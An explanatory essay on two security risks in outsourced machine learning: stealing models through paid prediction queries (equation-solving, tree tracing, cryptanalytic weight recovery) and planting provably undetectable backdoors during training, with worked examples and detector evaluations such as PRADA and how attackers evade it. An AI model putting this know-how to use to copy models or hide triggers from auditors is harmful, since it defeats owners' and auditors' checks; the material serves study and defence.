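# Model stealing and hidden backdoors in outsourced machine learning

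## Buying predictions, buying training, and the risk in each

Machine learning produces software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The result is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and making a good one takes data, computing power and expertise. Many firms are short of at least one of these, so they buy predictions or training from others. Those that buy predictions send inputs to a prediction service, which uses a model the customer never sees to return predictions. Those that buy training give their data to a training service, which makes a model and either delivers it or runs it for them.

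When a customer buys predictions, the seller bears the risk, because the customer can ask enough questions to build a working copy of the model. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. A customer who buys training bears the risk instead, because the training service can plant a backdoor in the model it sells. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the planter can switch on by changing an input in a secret way.

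### A bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside provider, the fictional "Snoogle", to train a model that decides on loans. The model takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and answers yes or no. The example can be extended by having the bank put the finished model behind a web page, where applicants enter their details and get a decision. The bank is then both the customer of a training service and the operator of a prediction service. It has to worry about Snoogle, which trained the model, and about the people who query it, who may be real applicants or a rival lender posing as a few thousand applicants.

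The bank's model is a classifier, which takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, here "approve" or "refuse". If it is a neural network, it works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers a, multiplies them by weights w, adds constants b, and applies a simple fixed function φ to output φ(wa + b). The next layer does the same with that output. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has them and knows how the layers fit together can run it on their own computer.

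Training is the search for good weights. The training data are past applications, each with a label recording the right answer. The training algorithm starts from random weights (random initialisation), measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. Two runs on the same data from different random starts end at different weights, and the resulting models usually disagree about some applicants. This randomness makes it harder to copy a model by training a new one on its answers. It also lets a dishonest trainer hide a backdoor in the random numbers, since nobody expects them to follow a particular pattern.

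A query is one input sent to the model. For each query, the network computes a raw number for each label, called a logit. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the logits are 2 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", then e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, so the scores are roughly 0.88 and 0.12 and the label is "approve".

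### Who can see what

What a customer can do with a service depends heavily on how much of the model's output it reveals. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels, from least to most revealing: the winning label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few labels, all the scores, and all the logits. For the bank's two-label model, the middle three levels are equivalent, because a score of 0.88 for "approve" means the other score must be 0.12. For an image classifier with a thousand labels, they reveal very different amounts. Full access, meaning the complete description of the model with its weights, reveals more than any of the five.

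If a lending service returns only the word "approve", an applicant can't tell whether the model's score was 0.51 or 0.99. If it also returns the score, the applicant can raise the stated income by a hundred and see how much the score changes. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared five prediction services and found that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and BigML returned confidence scores, while PredictionIO did not. Amazon, Microsoft and Google kept the models on their own servers, while BigML and PredictionIO let users download them. Queries were cheap, with Google setting a minimum price of $0.50 per thousand. According to the paper, someone might copy a model to stop paying per query, to learn something about the private training data, or to study a fraud or spam filter offline until they find a way past it. A rival lender might have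 the first motive, and an applicant with something to hide might have the last.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes outsourced training as a short protocol. The user sends the trainer a description of the network and the training data, and the trainer sends back weights. The user then measures the model's accuracy on held-out examples that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the model only if it reaches a target. The target might come from the contract or from a simpler model that the user trained in-house.

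This is a sensible way to check average accuracy, but it reveals very little about how the classifier treats rare inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine Snoogle selling a "profile-cleaning" service on the side, which tells applicants how to alter the last digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves them. Such a change is called a trigger. If one ordinary application in a billion contained a trigger by accident, a test on 10,000 past applications would have about one chance in 100,000 of including one.

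| Arrangement | Attacker | What the attacker has | What the bank can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank runs a prediction service | Applicant or rival lender | Query access: labels, perhaps scores or logits | Its own model and the queries it receives |
| Bank buys training, weights delivered | Provider | Control of the training run, random numbers included | The full model |
| Bank buys training, provider hosts the model | Provider | Control of the training run and of the running model | Answers to its own queries |
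| Bank downloads a ready-made model | Whoever trained or published it | Control of the original training run | The full model |

Researchers call query access "black-box" and full access "white-box", but the terms apply to different people in the two literatures. They describe the attacker in work on extraction, but in work on backdoors, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, they describe the user who is looking for the backdoor. The dishonest trainer built the model and needs no access to it.

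### What counts as a copy

"Stealing a model" can mean several things. Jagielski and colleagues separate three standards for judging a copy, g, of the bank's model, f. Task accuracy is the share of realistic inputs on which g gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share on which g gives the same answer as f, right or wrong. Functional equivalence means that g(x) = f(x) for every input x, including inputs that no real applicant would send.

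Three applications are enough to distinguish these. A and B are ordinary. C lists the applicant's age as 212, and nothing like it occurs in the bank's real business.

| Application | Right answer | Bank's model | Accurate copy | Faithful copy | Identical copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| B | refuse | approve | refuse | approve | approve |
| C | none | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |

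On A and B, the accurate copy is right both times, which is better than the bank's own model manages, but its fidelity is only 50%. The faithful copy has 100% fidelity and repeats the bank's mistake on B. It still computes a different function, as C reveals. Only the identical copy matches everywhere. (Strictly, its scores would have to match as well as its labels.)

A rival lender would want the accurate copy, without the bank's mistakes. An applicant hoping for a loan that the bank ought to refuse would want a copy that reproduces those mistakes, because it could be used to find cases like B. A defence that spoils one kind of copy may therefore do little against the other.

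Recovering the bank's actual weights is not on the list, and for most networks it is impossible from queries alone. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a network of the common ReLU type, you can multiply everything going into a neuron (a single unit of a layer) by a positive number c and divide everything coming out of it by c without changing the network's behavior. You can also shuffle the neurons within a layer. Queries can't distinguish these versions, so an attacker can at best recover a network that computes the same function.

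Copies made by training fall well short of that ceiling. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on the original model's labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and varied only the randomness in training. The copies agreed with the original on 93.7% of test pictures when they shared its random starting weights and data order, and on 93.4% when they shared neither. On random noise, agreement dropped to between 59% and 66%. A copyist who wants closer agreement has to work out the weights by some method other than training.

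High fidelity and high accuracy don't always go together in language models either, where fidelity has to mean that the copy's text closely resembles the original model's. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six copying methods under matched conditions. The method with the highest fidelity did not have the highest accuracy on tasks, and a method called Model Leeching came close to the best accuracy with the lowest fidelity of the six.

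### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some kinds of model, a provider can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect. The result covers future algorithms as well as existing ones, but it holds only under certain conditions.

Cryptographers call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem size n. At n = 300, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 27 million, which a laptop can do in a moment. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The definition covers only growth, so it doesn't determine how long an algorithm takes at any particular n.

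Suppose the bank's auditor is given either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and runs a test on it. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. The advantage is 0 for a test that ignores the model and 1 for a perfect test. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below each of the fractions 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows. The two kinds may still differ. An auditor with unlimited time could try every possible backdoor key, the secret that lets its holder make triggers, until one worked.

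Statistical indistinguishability removes the limit on a test's running time. It requires a small total variation distance between the two kinds of model, which is the largest advantage any test could have, however much computation it uses. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are at distance 0.01. One could tell them apart over thousands of tosses, but no test can get an advantage above 0.01 from a single toss, and a bank that buys one model is in the position of someone who sees one toss. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a class of deep networks, even against an auditor who has all the weights. Their distance is small rather than negligible, so the guarantee is weaker in that one respect.

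Proofs of computational undetectability depend on a hardness assumption. They show that an efficient detector could be turned into an efficient solver for some problem that cryptographers believe has none. The assumption may be generic, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Or it may concern a particular problem, such as finding the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Bogdanov and colleagues need no assumption to hide their backdoor, but they do need one to keep other people from using it, because anyone with unlimited computing time could find the key by exhaustive search.

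A hardness assumption is a belief that has survived attack, and in late 2026 the attacks got better. In July, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic scheme and that nobody expected them to. But on 5 December, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

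The assumptions behind the backdoor proofs have held up fairly well so far. The two companies say their findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a separate set of results from Anthropic includes a much faster quantum attack on certain lattices with special algebraic structure. It includes no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and some of the results strengthen the case that these are secure. The lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, which have no special structure to exploit.

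Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the new attack gives an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use, so deployed systems are safe from it for now. Similarly, a bank cannot tell from a proof about what happens as n grows whether a good detector could find a backdoor in a particular model of a given size.

### Both arrangements in 2026

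The typical prediction service is now a language model behind an API, an interface through which customers' programs send text and get text back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. The lowest tier on the page allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute. At those rates, a customer could send a million queries of 100 tokens each and get answers of the same length in three hours and twenty minutes for $6,000, if the model used no extra tokens for reasoning. Astra is no longer the newest model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* for November recommends the GPT-6.2 family.

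Customers now get less detailed scores than they did in 2016. A language model picks each token from a long list of candidates, and its scores are the probabilities of those candidates. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that the GPT-5.4 series returns the probability of the chosen token but an error or an empty list for the alternatives. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user says that OpenAI's reasoning models have offered no probabilities since o1-preview. These customer reports do not quite agree, but both describe a service that returns little more than text. Text alone is still enough for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Copyists did this on a large scale against Claude, GPT and Gemini between 2024 and 2026.

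Customers of training services now often start from an existing model and pay for fine-tuning, a further round of training on their own data. The provider then keeps the weights and hosts the result, so a bank can only query its own model. OpenAI is leaving this business. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft kept fine-tuning for two older OpenAI models open on its own platform, where it counted hundreds of customers. The software firm Tessl reports that enterprises can still buy fine-tuning for Gemini through Google and for Claude through Amazon.

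Alternatively, the bank can download a model's weights and fine-tune it in-house. The bank then has full access to the model and doesn't depend on a provider's schedule for retiring it. But the bank did not run the original training, and as Bogdanov and colleagues observe, only a few laboratories in the world train the large general-purpose models that everyone else builds on.

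## Amazon and BigML, 2016: copying simple models through paid predictions

In 2016, Amazon's prediction service returned scores with 16 significant digits, and BigML's returned them with five decimal places. Few honest customers need that much precision. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker could use these scores to rebuild a model, sometimes exactly, for a few cents. They trained most of the target models in their own accounts, attacked them through the ordinary query interface, and reported the attacks to the affected companies in February 2016. Much of the later research on model extraction builds on their paper, and *Navigating the Deep* (2025) places it near the beginning of the work on recovering deeper networks exactly.

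### Solving for the weights

The easiest target was logistic regression, which all five services in the study offered. Suppose the bank's loan model uses logistic regression, and each application is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d. The model multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the products and an offset β to get a total t = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + β. It then converts t into a score p for "approve" between 0 and 1, using p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

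Anyone who sees the score can run that last step backwards. The odds p/(1 − p) equal eᵗ, so the logarithm of the odds is t itself:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + β

The attacker chose the x values and can compute the left-hand side from the answer, so each query gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the offset. With d + 1 queries, chosen so that no equation follows from the others, the attacker can solve for all the unknowns.

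Take a model with two features, weights 2 and −1, and offset 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Query | Score returned | Log-odds | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | about 0.5 | offset = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | about 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | about −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The number of queries, and therefore the cost of copying the model, doesn't depend on how much data the bank used for training. The attacker can also send all the queries in one batch, because none depends on an earlier answer. In local tests on two-label models, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every tested input, and their scores were off by less than a billionth on average.

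Designers of new systems still have to allow for this calculation. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes a classifier that several organisations train together but none may see. To classify a text, an organisation runs a public language model on its own computer to turn the text into 768 numbers, then sends them encrypted to the shared last layer. That layer is linear, so 769 answers with scores would be enough to calculate it. The system therefore returns only the label and limits how many queries each organisation can make.

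### More labels and small neural networks

A logistic model with c labels has d weights and an offset for each label, or c(d + 1) numbers in all. Each query returns c scores and so provides several equations. Tramèr and colleagues solved these equations by training a copy in the usual way to match the original model's scores. With a standard penalty on large weights, the error for this kind of model has only one minimum, so training can't get stuck at a worse solution. One five-label model, trained on US census records, had 530 unknowns. A copy made from 265 queries matched its predictions on 99.96% of test records, and one made from 530 queries matched them on all test records.

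Neural networks are harder to copy, because the search can settle on a solution that fits the answers fairly well but not perfectly. A network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, trained on the same records, had 2,225 unknowns. The copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test records when the number of queries was half the number of unknowns, and on 99.96% when it was five times the number of unknowns.

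Copying a model also reduced the number of queries needed to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a recognisable face from a face-recognition model with about 20,600 queries, so a model that recognised 40 people would require some 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues copied such a model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own machine.

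### Tracing the branches of a decision tree

BigML let its users charge others for predictions from decision trees, and equation-solving doesn't work on those. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each on one feature, that lead to a leaf, which holds a label and a score. Every applicant who reaches the same leaf gets the same score. If you raise an applicant's income gradually, the score stays the same until they reach a different leaf, and then it jumps.

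The attack uses the jumps. Scores have five decimal places, so a leaf's label and score together often identify it. In four of the eight public BigML trees in the study, every leaf or all but one had a unique combination of the two.

Say an applicant with an income of $50,000 gets "approve, 0.83712". The attacker resubmits the application with an income of $0 and then $100,000, changing nothing else. If either answer differs, the tree tests income on the path to that leaf. The attacker can locate a threshold to the nearest dollar in about 17 queries by repeatedly halving the interval. For a feature with a short list of values, such as type of housing, the attacker tries them all. Testing each feature this way gives the exact conditions for reaching the leaf, along with applications that land in other leaves. The attacker then repeats the procedure on those applications until no new leaves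 turn up.

BigML also accepted applications with blanks, which made the attack easier. When a prediction reached a question about a missing feature, BigML stopped there and returned the label and score stored at that point, along with the name of the feature. An attacker could start with an entirely blank application, learn the tree's first question, and work down one layer at a time. For a large tree trained on tax records, this cut the attack from 101,057 queries to 29,609. Blanks also helped when several leaves shared the same label and score. One tree, which predicted how people like their steak cooked, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The copy matched this tree on 92.45% of test records without blanks and on all of them with blanks.

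### What the attacks on the two services cost

Tramèr and colleagues reported these results for Amazon and BigML. Every copy matched its original on 100% of the inputs they tested.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic, 2 labels | Circles (synthetic points) | 278 | 28 s |
| Amazon | Logistic, 3 labels | Iris (flower measurements) | 644 | 68 s |
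| Amazon | Logistic, 10 labels | Digits (handwriting) | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Logistic, 2 labels | Adult (census income) | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Decision tree, 26 leaves | German Credit (loan risk) | 1,150 | 631 s |
| BigML | Decision tree, 193 leaves | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 s |

Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so the most expensive of its four models cost 15 cents to copy. Copying the Circles model took more than the three queries its two features would suggest, because Amazon's default settings sorted each number into bins before applying the weights, which its documentation only partly described. The attackers used most of their queries to find the edges of the bins by looking for the points where the score changed. Amazon also accepted blank values and treated them as zeros, which let the attackers isolate one weight at a time.

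The German Credit tree is close to the bank's loan classifier. The researchers put it up for sale from one account and copied it from another, recovering every path. Any customer who expected to need more than 1,150 predictions would have saved money by doing the same. (Without blanks the attack took 1,722 queries and about 17 minutes.)

These demonstrations used public data, and the attackers knew the type of model from the service or its documentation. But an attacker who doesn't know the type can still collect one set of answers, fit several types of model to some of them, and keep the copy that best predicts the rest.

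### Rounding the scores, or leaving them out

The obvious remedy is to return less information. If the service in the worked example rounds to two decimal places, the attacker sees 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and computes an offset of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98. All three are slightly too small in magnitude, but by nearly the same proportion, so the line between "approve" and "refuse" hardly moves.

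In the experiments, rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack against logistic models with several labels. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still far outperformed an attack using labels alone. Classification trees were more sensitive to rounding, because it gives more leaves the same score. For two of the trees, the attack worked just as well until scores were rounded to two decimals. For the others, rounding to three or four decimals seriously weakened the attack. Rounding did not protect trees that predict a quantity, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

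A service can also return only the label, in which case the attacker has to find the boundary between the labels. Lowd and Meek's 2005 method starts with one approved and one refused application and keeps halving the distance between them until it reaches a point where the answer flips. At that point the total t is almost exactly zero. Enough such points determine the weights, apart from a common scale that can't be recovered from labels. Another method trains a rough copy, queries the original where the copy's predictions are least certain, and retrains. With 827 queries on average, its copies of two-label logistic models matched the originals on over 99% of tested inputs.

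| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Label-only cost at Amazon's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 2 labels | 41 | 2,050 | $0.21 |
| Logistic, several labels | 260 | 26,000 | $2.60 |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | 108,200 | $10.82 |

These are averages from Tramèr and colleagues. For the neural networks, the comparison makes the label-only attack look better than it was, because it reached 99.16% agreement on test data while the attack with scores passed 99.9%. They doubted that copying a network this way would save anyone money, but someone trying to get past a fraud filter would probably still pay eleven dollars to do it.

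The increase makes sense because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while a 16-digit score can carry about 53. Withholding the score reduces what a copyist can learn from each answer, but the service still has to give honest customers true information about the model, and the copyist gets the same information.

Withholding scores gives more protection to large image classifiers with many labels. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) copied several of these by sending them photographs from a general collection. One classifier identified 200 bird species with 77.2% accuracy. A copy made from its full scores was 54.8% accurate, and a copy made from its labels alone was 18.0% accurate. For a classifier of 43 traffic signs, the two copies were 92.4% and 91.6% accurate, so withholding scores would have given the seller almost no protection.

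### What learning theory says about the price

Learning theorists were studying this problem long before anyone sold predictions. In learning from membership queries, a learner chooses inputs, receives their labels, and tries to reconstruct the rule that produced them. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that every algorithm for this task is also an extraction attack that uses the same number of queries. A service that returns only labels therefore can't protect any class of model that theorists know how to learn with few queries.

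This is true of linear classifiers. Suppose the bank approves everyone above a certain income. Finding the cut-off to within a fraction ε of the income range takes roughly 1/ε random applicants. If you choose the incomes yourself, you can halve the interval each time and need only about log₂(1/ε) queries. For one part in a million, that is 20 queries instead of about a million. With d features, the number grows roughly as d × log(1/ε). Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered a linear classifier with 64 features, to within 0.0001, using 900 labels, which would cost nine cents at Amazon's price.

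They also tested a service that deliberately gives some wrong answers. If it flips each answer independently with a fixed probability below one half, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. A better method recovered the same classifier from a service that gave the wrong label 40% of the time, using 36,546 queries at a total cost of $3.65. No bank would buy predictions that inaccurate, so this defence would make the service unsellable well before it protected the model. Making the errors depend on the input defeated the algorithms that choose their own queries, but ordinary learning from a fixed set of examples still succeeded.

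For decision trees with yes-or-no features, an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour finds a copy that agrees with the tree on nearly all inputs, when every input is equally likely. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of features and the size of the tree. An exact copy can take many more queries, because the number needed by the known label-only method grows with 2 to the power of the tree's depth. One of the BigML trees, a spam filter, was 29 levels deep, and 2²⁹ is about 537 million. Tramèr and colleagues copied it almost perfectly in 21,808 queries by using confidence scores and inputs with some features left blank.

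Real applicants aren't spread evenly over all possible inputs, and without that assumption, learning a decision tree has been proved hard. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) covers a learner that must handle any distribution of inputs and must produce a decision tree. NP-hard means that an efficient method for this would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof applies when the learner's tree can be no larger than the original, and *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to learners allowed a somewhat larger one. Such results are rare, and the 2024 paper reports only one other known for learners with queries, about formulas that join several lists of conditions with "or".

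A seller shouldn't rely on these proofs. They show that no efficient method can copy every tree, unless all those other problems are easy too, but the trees people sell may be easy to copy. The proofs also require the copy to be a small tree, and a rival lender could just as well use a neural network that gives the same answers.

Some models are expensive to copy for a simpler reason. For example, a model might refuse every loan application except one secret one out of 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Each query rules out only one candidate, so copying the model exactly is infeasible. But a copy that refuses everybody is wrong about only one application, which might be good enough for a rival lender.

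### PRADA and the search for suspicious queries

If a service can't make its answers safe, it can try to identify copiers from their queries. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a detector for decision trees that records queries and stopped the tree attack almost immediately. Its evaluation also includes an attacker who hides each attack query among 40 harmless ones, which makes copying slower and more expensive.

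*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for attempts to copy neural networks. It targets copyists who have few real images and make more by altering them. Because the alterations are of a fixed size, the distances between these images cluster at a few values, whereas the distances between an ordinary customer's images tend to follow a bell curve. The detector measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query by the same customer with the same label, using only a selection of the earlier queries to save memory. Once it has more than 100 distances, it applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a number W between 0 and 1 that falls as the data depart from a bell curve. If W drops below a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

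On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected one earlier attack after 120 queries, about 20 queries after the attacker had switched from real images to altered ones, and raised no false alarms. On a classifier of traffic signs, with the threshold at 0.87, it missed an attack that altered images in larger steps. Raising the threshold to 0.94 let PRADA detect the attack, but caused many false alarms over a customer whose camera photographed the same sign repeatedly as they drove towards it.

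PRADA would have been little use against the attacks on Amazon's logistic models. Solving for the weights of a two-label model took 41 queries on average, so most such attacks would have ended before PRADA's test began. Equation-solving also needs only random inputs, and the distances between these are close to a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues even used random images as an example of innocent traffic. When they tried the 2016 attack on neural networks, it opened with 5,000 random queries, and PRADA detected it only after those. They argued that this mattered little because the attack copied deep networks poorly anyway.

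The PRADA paper also estimates that an attacker who added dummy queries to restore the bell curve would need at least three to ten times as many dummies as attack queries. Several simple ways of generating the dummies failed. An attacker could avoid detection altogether by spreading the attack over enough accounts, since PRADA checks each customer's queries separately.

Some attacks, such as Knockoff nets, send real photographs instead of manufactured images, which PRADA was not designed to catch. Atli and colleagues, who included several of PRADA's designers, responded with a filter to detect pictures unrelated to the model's task. It recognised up to 99% of the attack's queries, but did poorly on a general classifier with 256 kinds of object. They concluded that detection would fail against an attacker who knows what the model is for and collects suitable pictures, as a rival lender might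 collect realistic loan applications, because those queries look like any other customer's.

The same difficulty has carried over to language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* includes PRADA among its query detectors, and finds that questions drawn from an ordinary pool remain largely indistinguishable from normal use. *MISLEADER* (2025) changes the model so that its answers stay accurate but make poor training material, instead of trying to tell customers apart. Since honest customers and copyists get the same answers, such a defence can't change the answers much before honest customers notice.

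## Recovering a small neural network's exact weights from its answers

A copy made by training usually matches the original on ordinary inputs but differs on unusual ones. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, avoided this for small neural networks by calculating the weights from the answers. They borrowed the idea from differential cryptanalysis, in which a codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ slightly and compares the results. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand attackers who choose the messages. People train neural networks for accuracy, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be very surprising if the networks also withstood such attackers.

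The attacker knows how many layers and neurons the network has, can send it any numbers as input, and sees the full raw output. The network computes in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Its neurons use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Why the answers have bends

A ReLU neuron is on when its total input is positive and off when it is negative. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output follows a straight line as the input changes. When a neuron switches, its contribution appears or disappears and the slope changes abruptly. The graph of a network with one input is therefore a chain of straight segments that meet where neurons switch.

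With more inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The neuron's weights determine the boundary's position and tilt, so an attacker who finds enough bends can work backwards from them to the weights.

### Two hidden neurons, worked by hand

Suppose the attacker knows that a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

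f(x) = v₁ × ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ × ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c

There are seven unknown numbers. The attacker sends eight queries.

| Query | Answer | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 9 and 8 | On the left, the output follows the line 9 − 2x |
| 5 and 6 | 25 and 31 | On the right, it follows the line 6x − 5 |
| 1.75 | 10 | The two lines cross here at 5.5, so a single bend can't explain the answers |
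| 2 | 11 | Together with the last answer, this gives a middle line, 4x + 3 |
| 1 | 7 | The left and middle lines cross here at 7, so this is a bend |
| 4 | 19 | The middle and right lines cross here at 19, so this is the other bend |

The real attack searches the same way along random lines through the input space. It predicts where two segments should meet, queries the network at that point, and splits the interval if the prediction is wrong.

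The slope rises by 6 at the first bend, from −2 to 4, and by 2 at the second, from 4 to 6. Each change equals one neuron's output weight times the size of its input weight. The attacker can't tell whether the 6 is 3 × 2 or 6 × 1, and can choose input weights of size 1 and output weights of 6 and 2.

The attacker still needs to find the sign inside each ReLU. To the left of both bends, the first neuron contributes a slope of 0 if it is ReLU(x − 1) and −6 if it is ReLU(1 − x). The second contributes 0 if it is ReLU(x − 4) and −2 if it is ReLU(4 − x). The four combinations would give the leftmost segment a slope of 0, −6, −2 or −8. The attacker measured −2, so the neurons are ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(4 − x). At x = 0 they contribute 0 and 8, and the answer was 9, so c = 1.

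The copy is 6 × ReLU(x − 1) + 2 × ReLU(4 − x) + 1. The original is 3 × ReLU(2x − 2) + 2 × ReLU(4 − x) + 1. Their weights differ, but the two networks give the same answer for every x.

No query can reveal how the original network divided that 6 between its two layers, or which neuron came first. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list some other changes that don't affect the outputs, such as merging two identical neurons or deleting one whose output the next layer multiplies by zero. There may be more, since Carlini and colleagues found copies whose outputs matched the original's almost perfectly but whose weights they could not align with the original's.

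### More inputs and more layers

In a network with many inputs, each first-layer neuron has a weight for each input. At a bend, the attacker changes one input at a time and measures how much the slope jumps. If the jump is 6 along income and 3 along age, the income weight is twice the size of the age weight. Changing both together gives a jump of 9 if the weights have the same sign and 3 if they have opposite signs. Repeating this for every input gives all the weights up to a common factor. The neuron's total is zero at the bend, which gives its offset up to the same factor. The size of the factor doesn't matter, but its sign does, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) are different functions.

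A random line also crosses bends from deeper layers. The attacker doesn't know which layer a bend belongs to, so they treat each one as if it came from the first layer. Two bends from the same first-layer neuron then give the same weights, while bends from deeper neurons give results that don't match, so the attacker keeps the weights that turn up more than once.

After settling the signs, the attacker can calculate the first layer's output for any input. They then treat those outputs as the inputs to a smaller network and repeat the process, but they can't set these new inputs freely. About half of them are zero at any given point, and a weight that multiplies zero has no effect on the answer. The attacker therefore measures each neuron at several bends, where different inputs are nonzero, and joins the partial lists of weights where they overlap. The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker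 can find its weights by solving linear equations, as with the logistic models on Amazon.

The attacker can easily determine the signs when each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before. The attacker can then find two inputs, one that pushes a hidden neuron slightly above zero and one that pushes it slightly below, without moving the other neurons. Only the input that turns the neuron on changes the output. The attacker doesn't have this control in networks with wider layers, so Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer and check which one fitted the next layer, as in the worked example with its four combinations. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 128 has more than 10³⁸.

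### What the 2020 attack recovered

The largest network in the experiments classified handwritten digits. The attack recovered its weights in under an hour.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in the copy's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 0.00000004 |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | less than 10⁻¹² |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 0.00000009 |

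The last column is an upper bound over a whole region of inputs, including inputs that nobody tested. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the first size, and the output of its copy could be off by as much as 34. The new attack's three million queries would have cost about $300 at Amazon's 2016 price.

Much of the effort went into controlling rounding errors. To measure a change of slope, the attacker subtracts answers to inputs that are very close together, so most of the digits cancel. The resulting errors were about one part in a million in the first layer's weights and one in ten thousand in the second's, which could be enough to ruin the third's. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the rough copy to predict where each neuron's bends should be, found the real bends nearby, and solved for the weights again. This reduced the relative error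 from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

### Finding the signs without trying them all

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with methods whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons. They call the main one the "neuron wiggle". Starting at one of a neuron's bends, the attacker makes a small change to the input that shifts this neuron a lot and the others only a little, then makes the opposite change. One of these changes turns the neuron on, so the shift reaches the output, while the ReLU blocks the shift from the other. The direction with the larger effect on the output is usually the "on" side, but the other neurons can mask the difference, so the researchers combined evidence from 200 bends per neuron.

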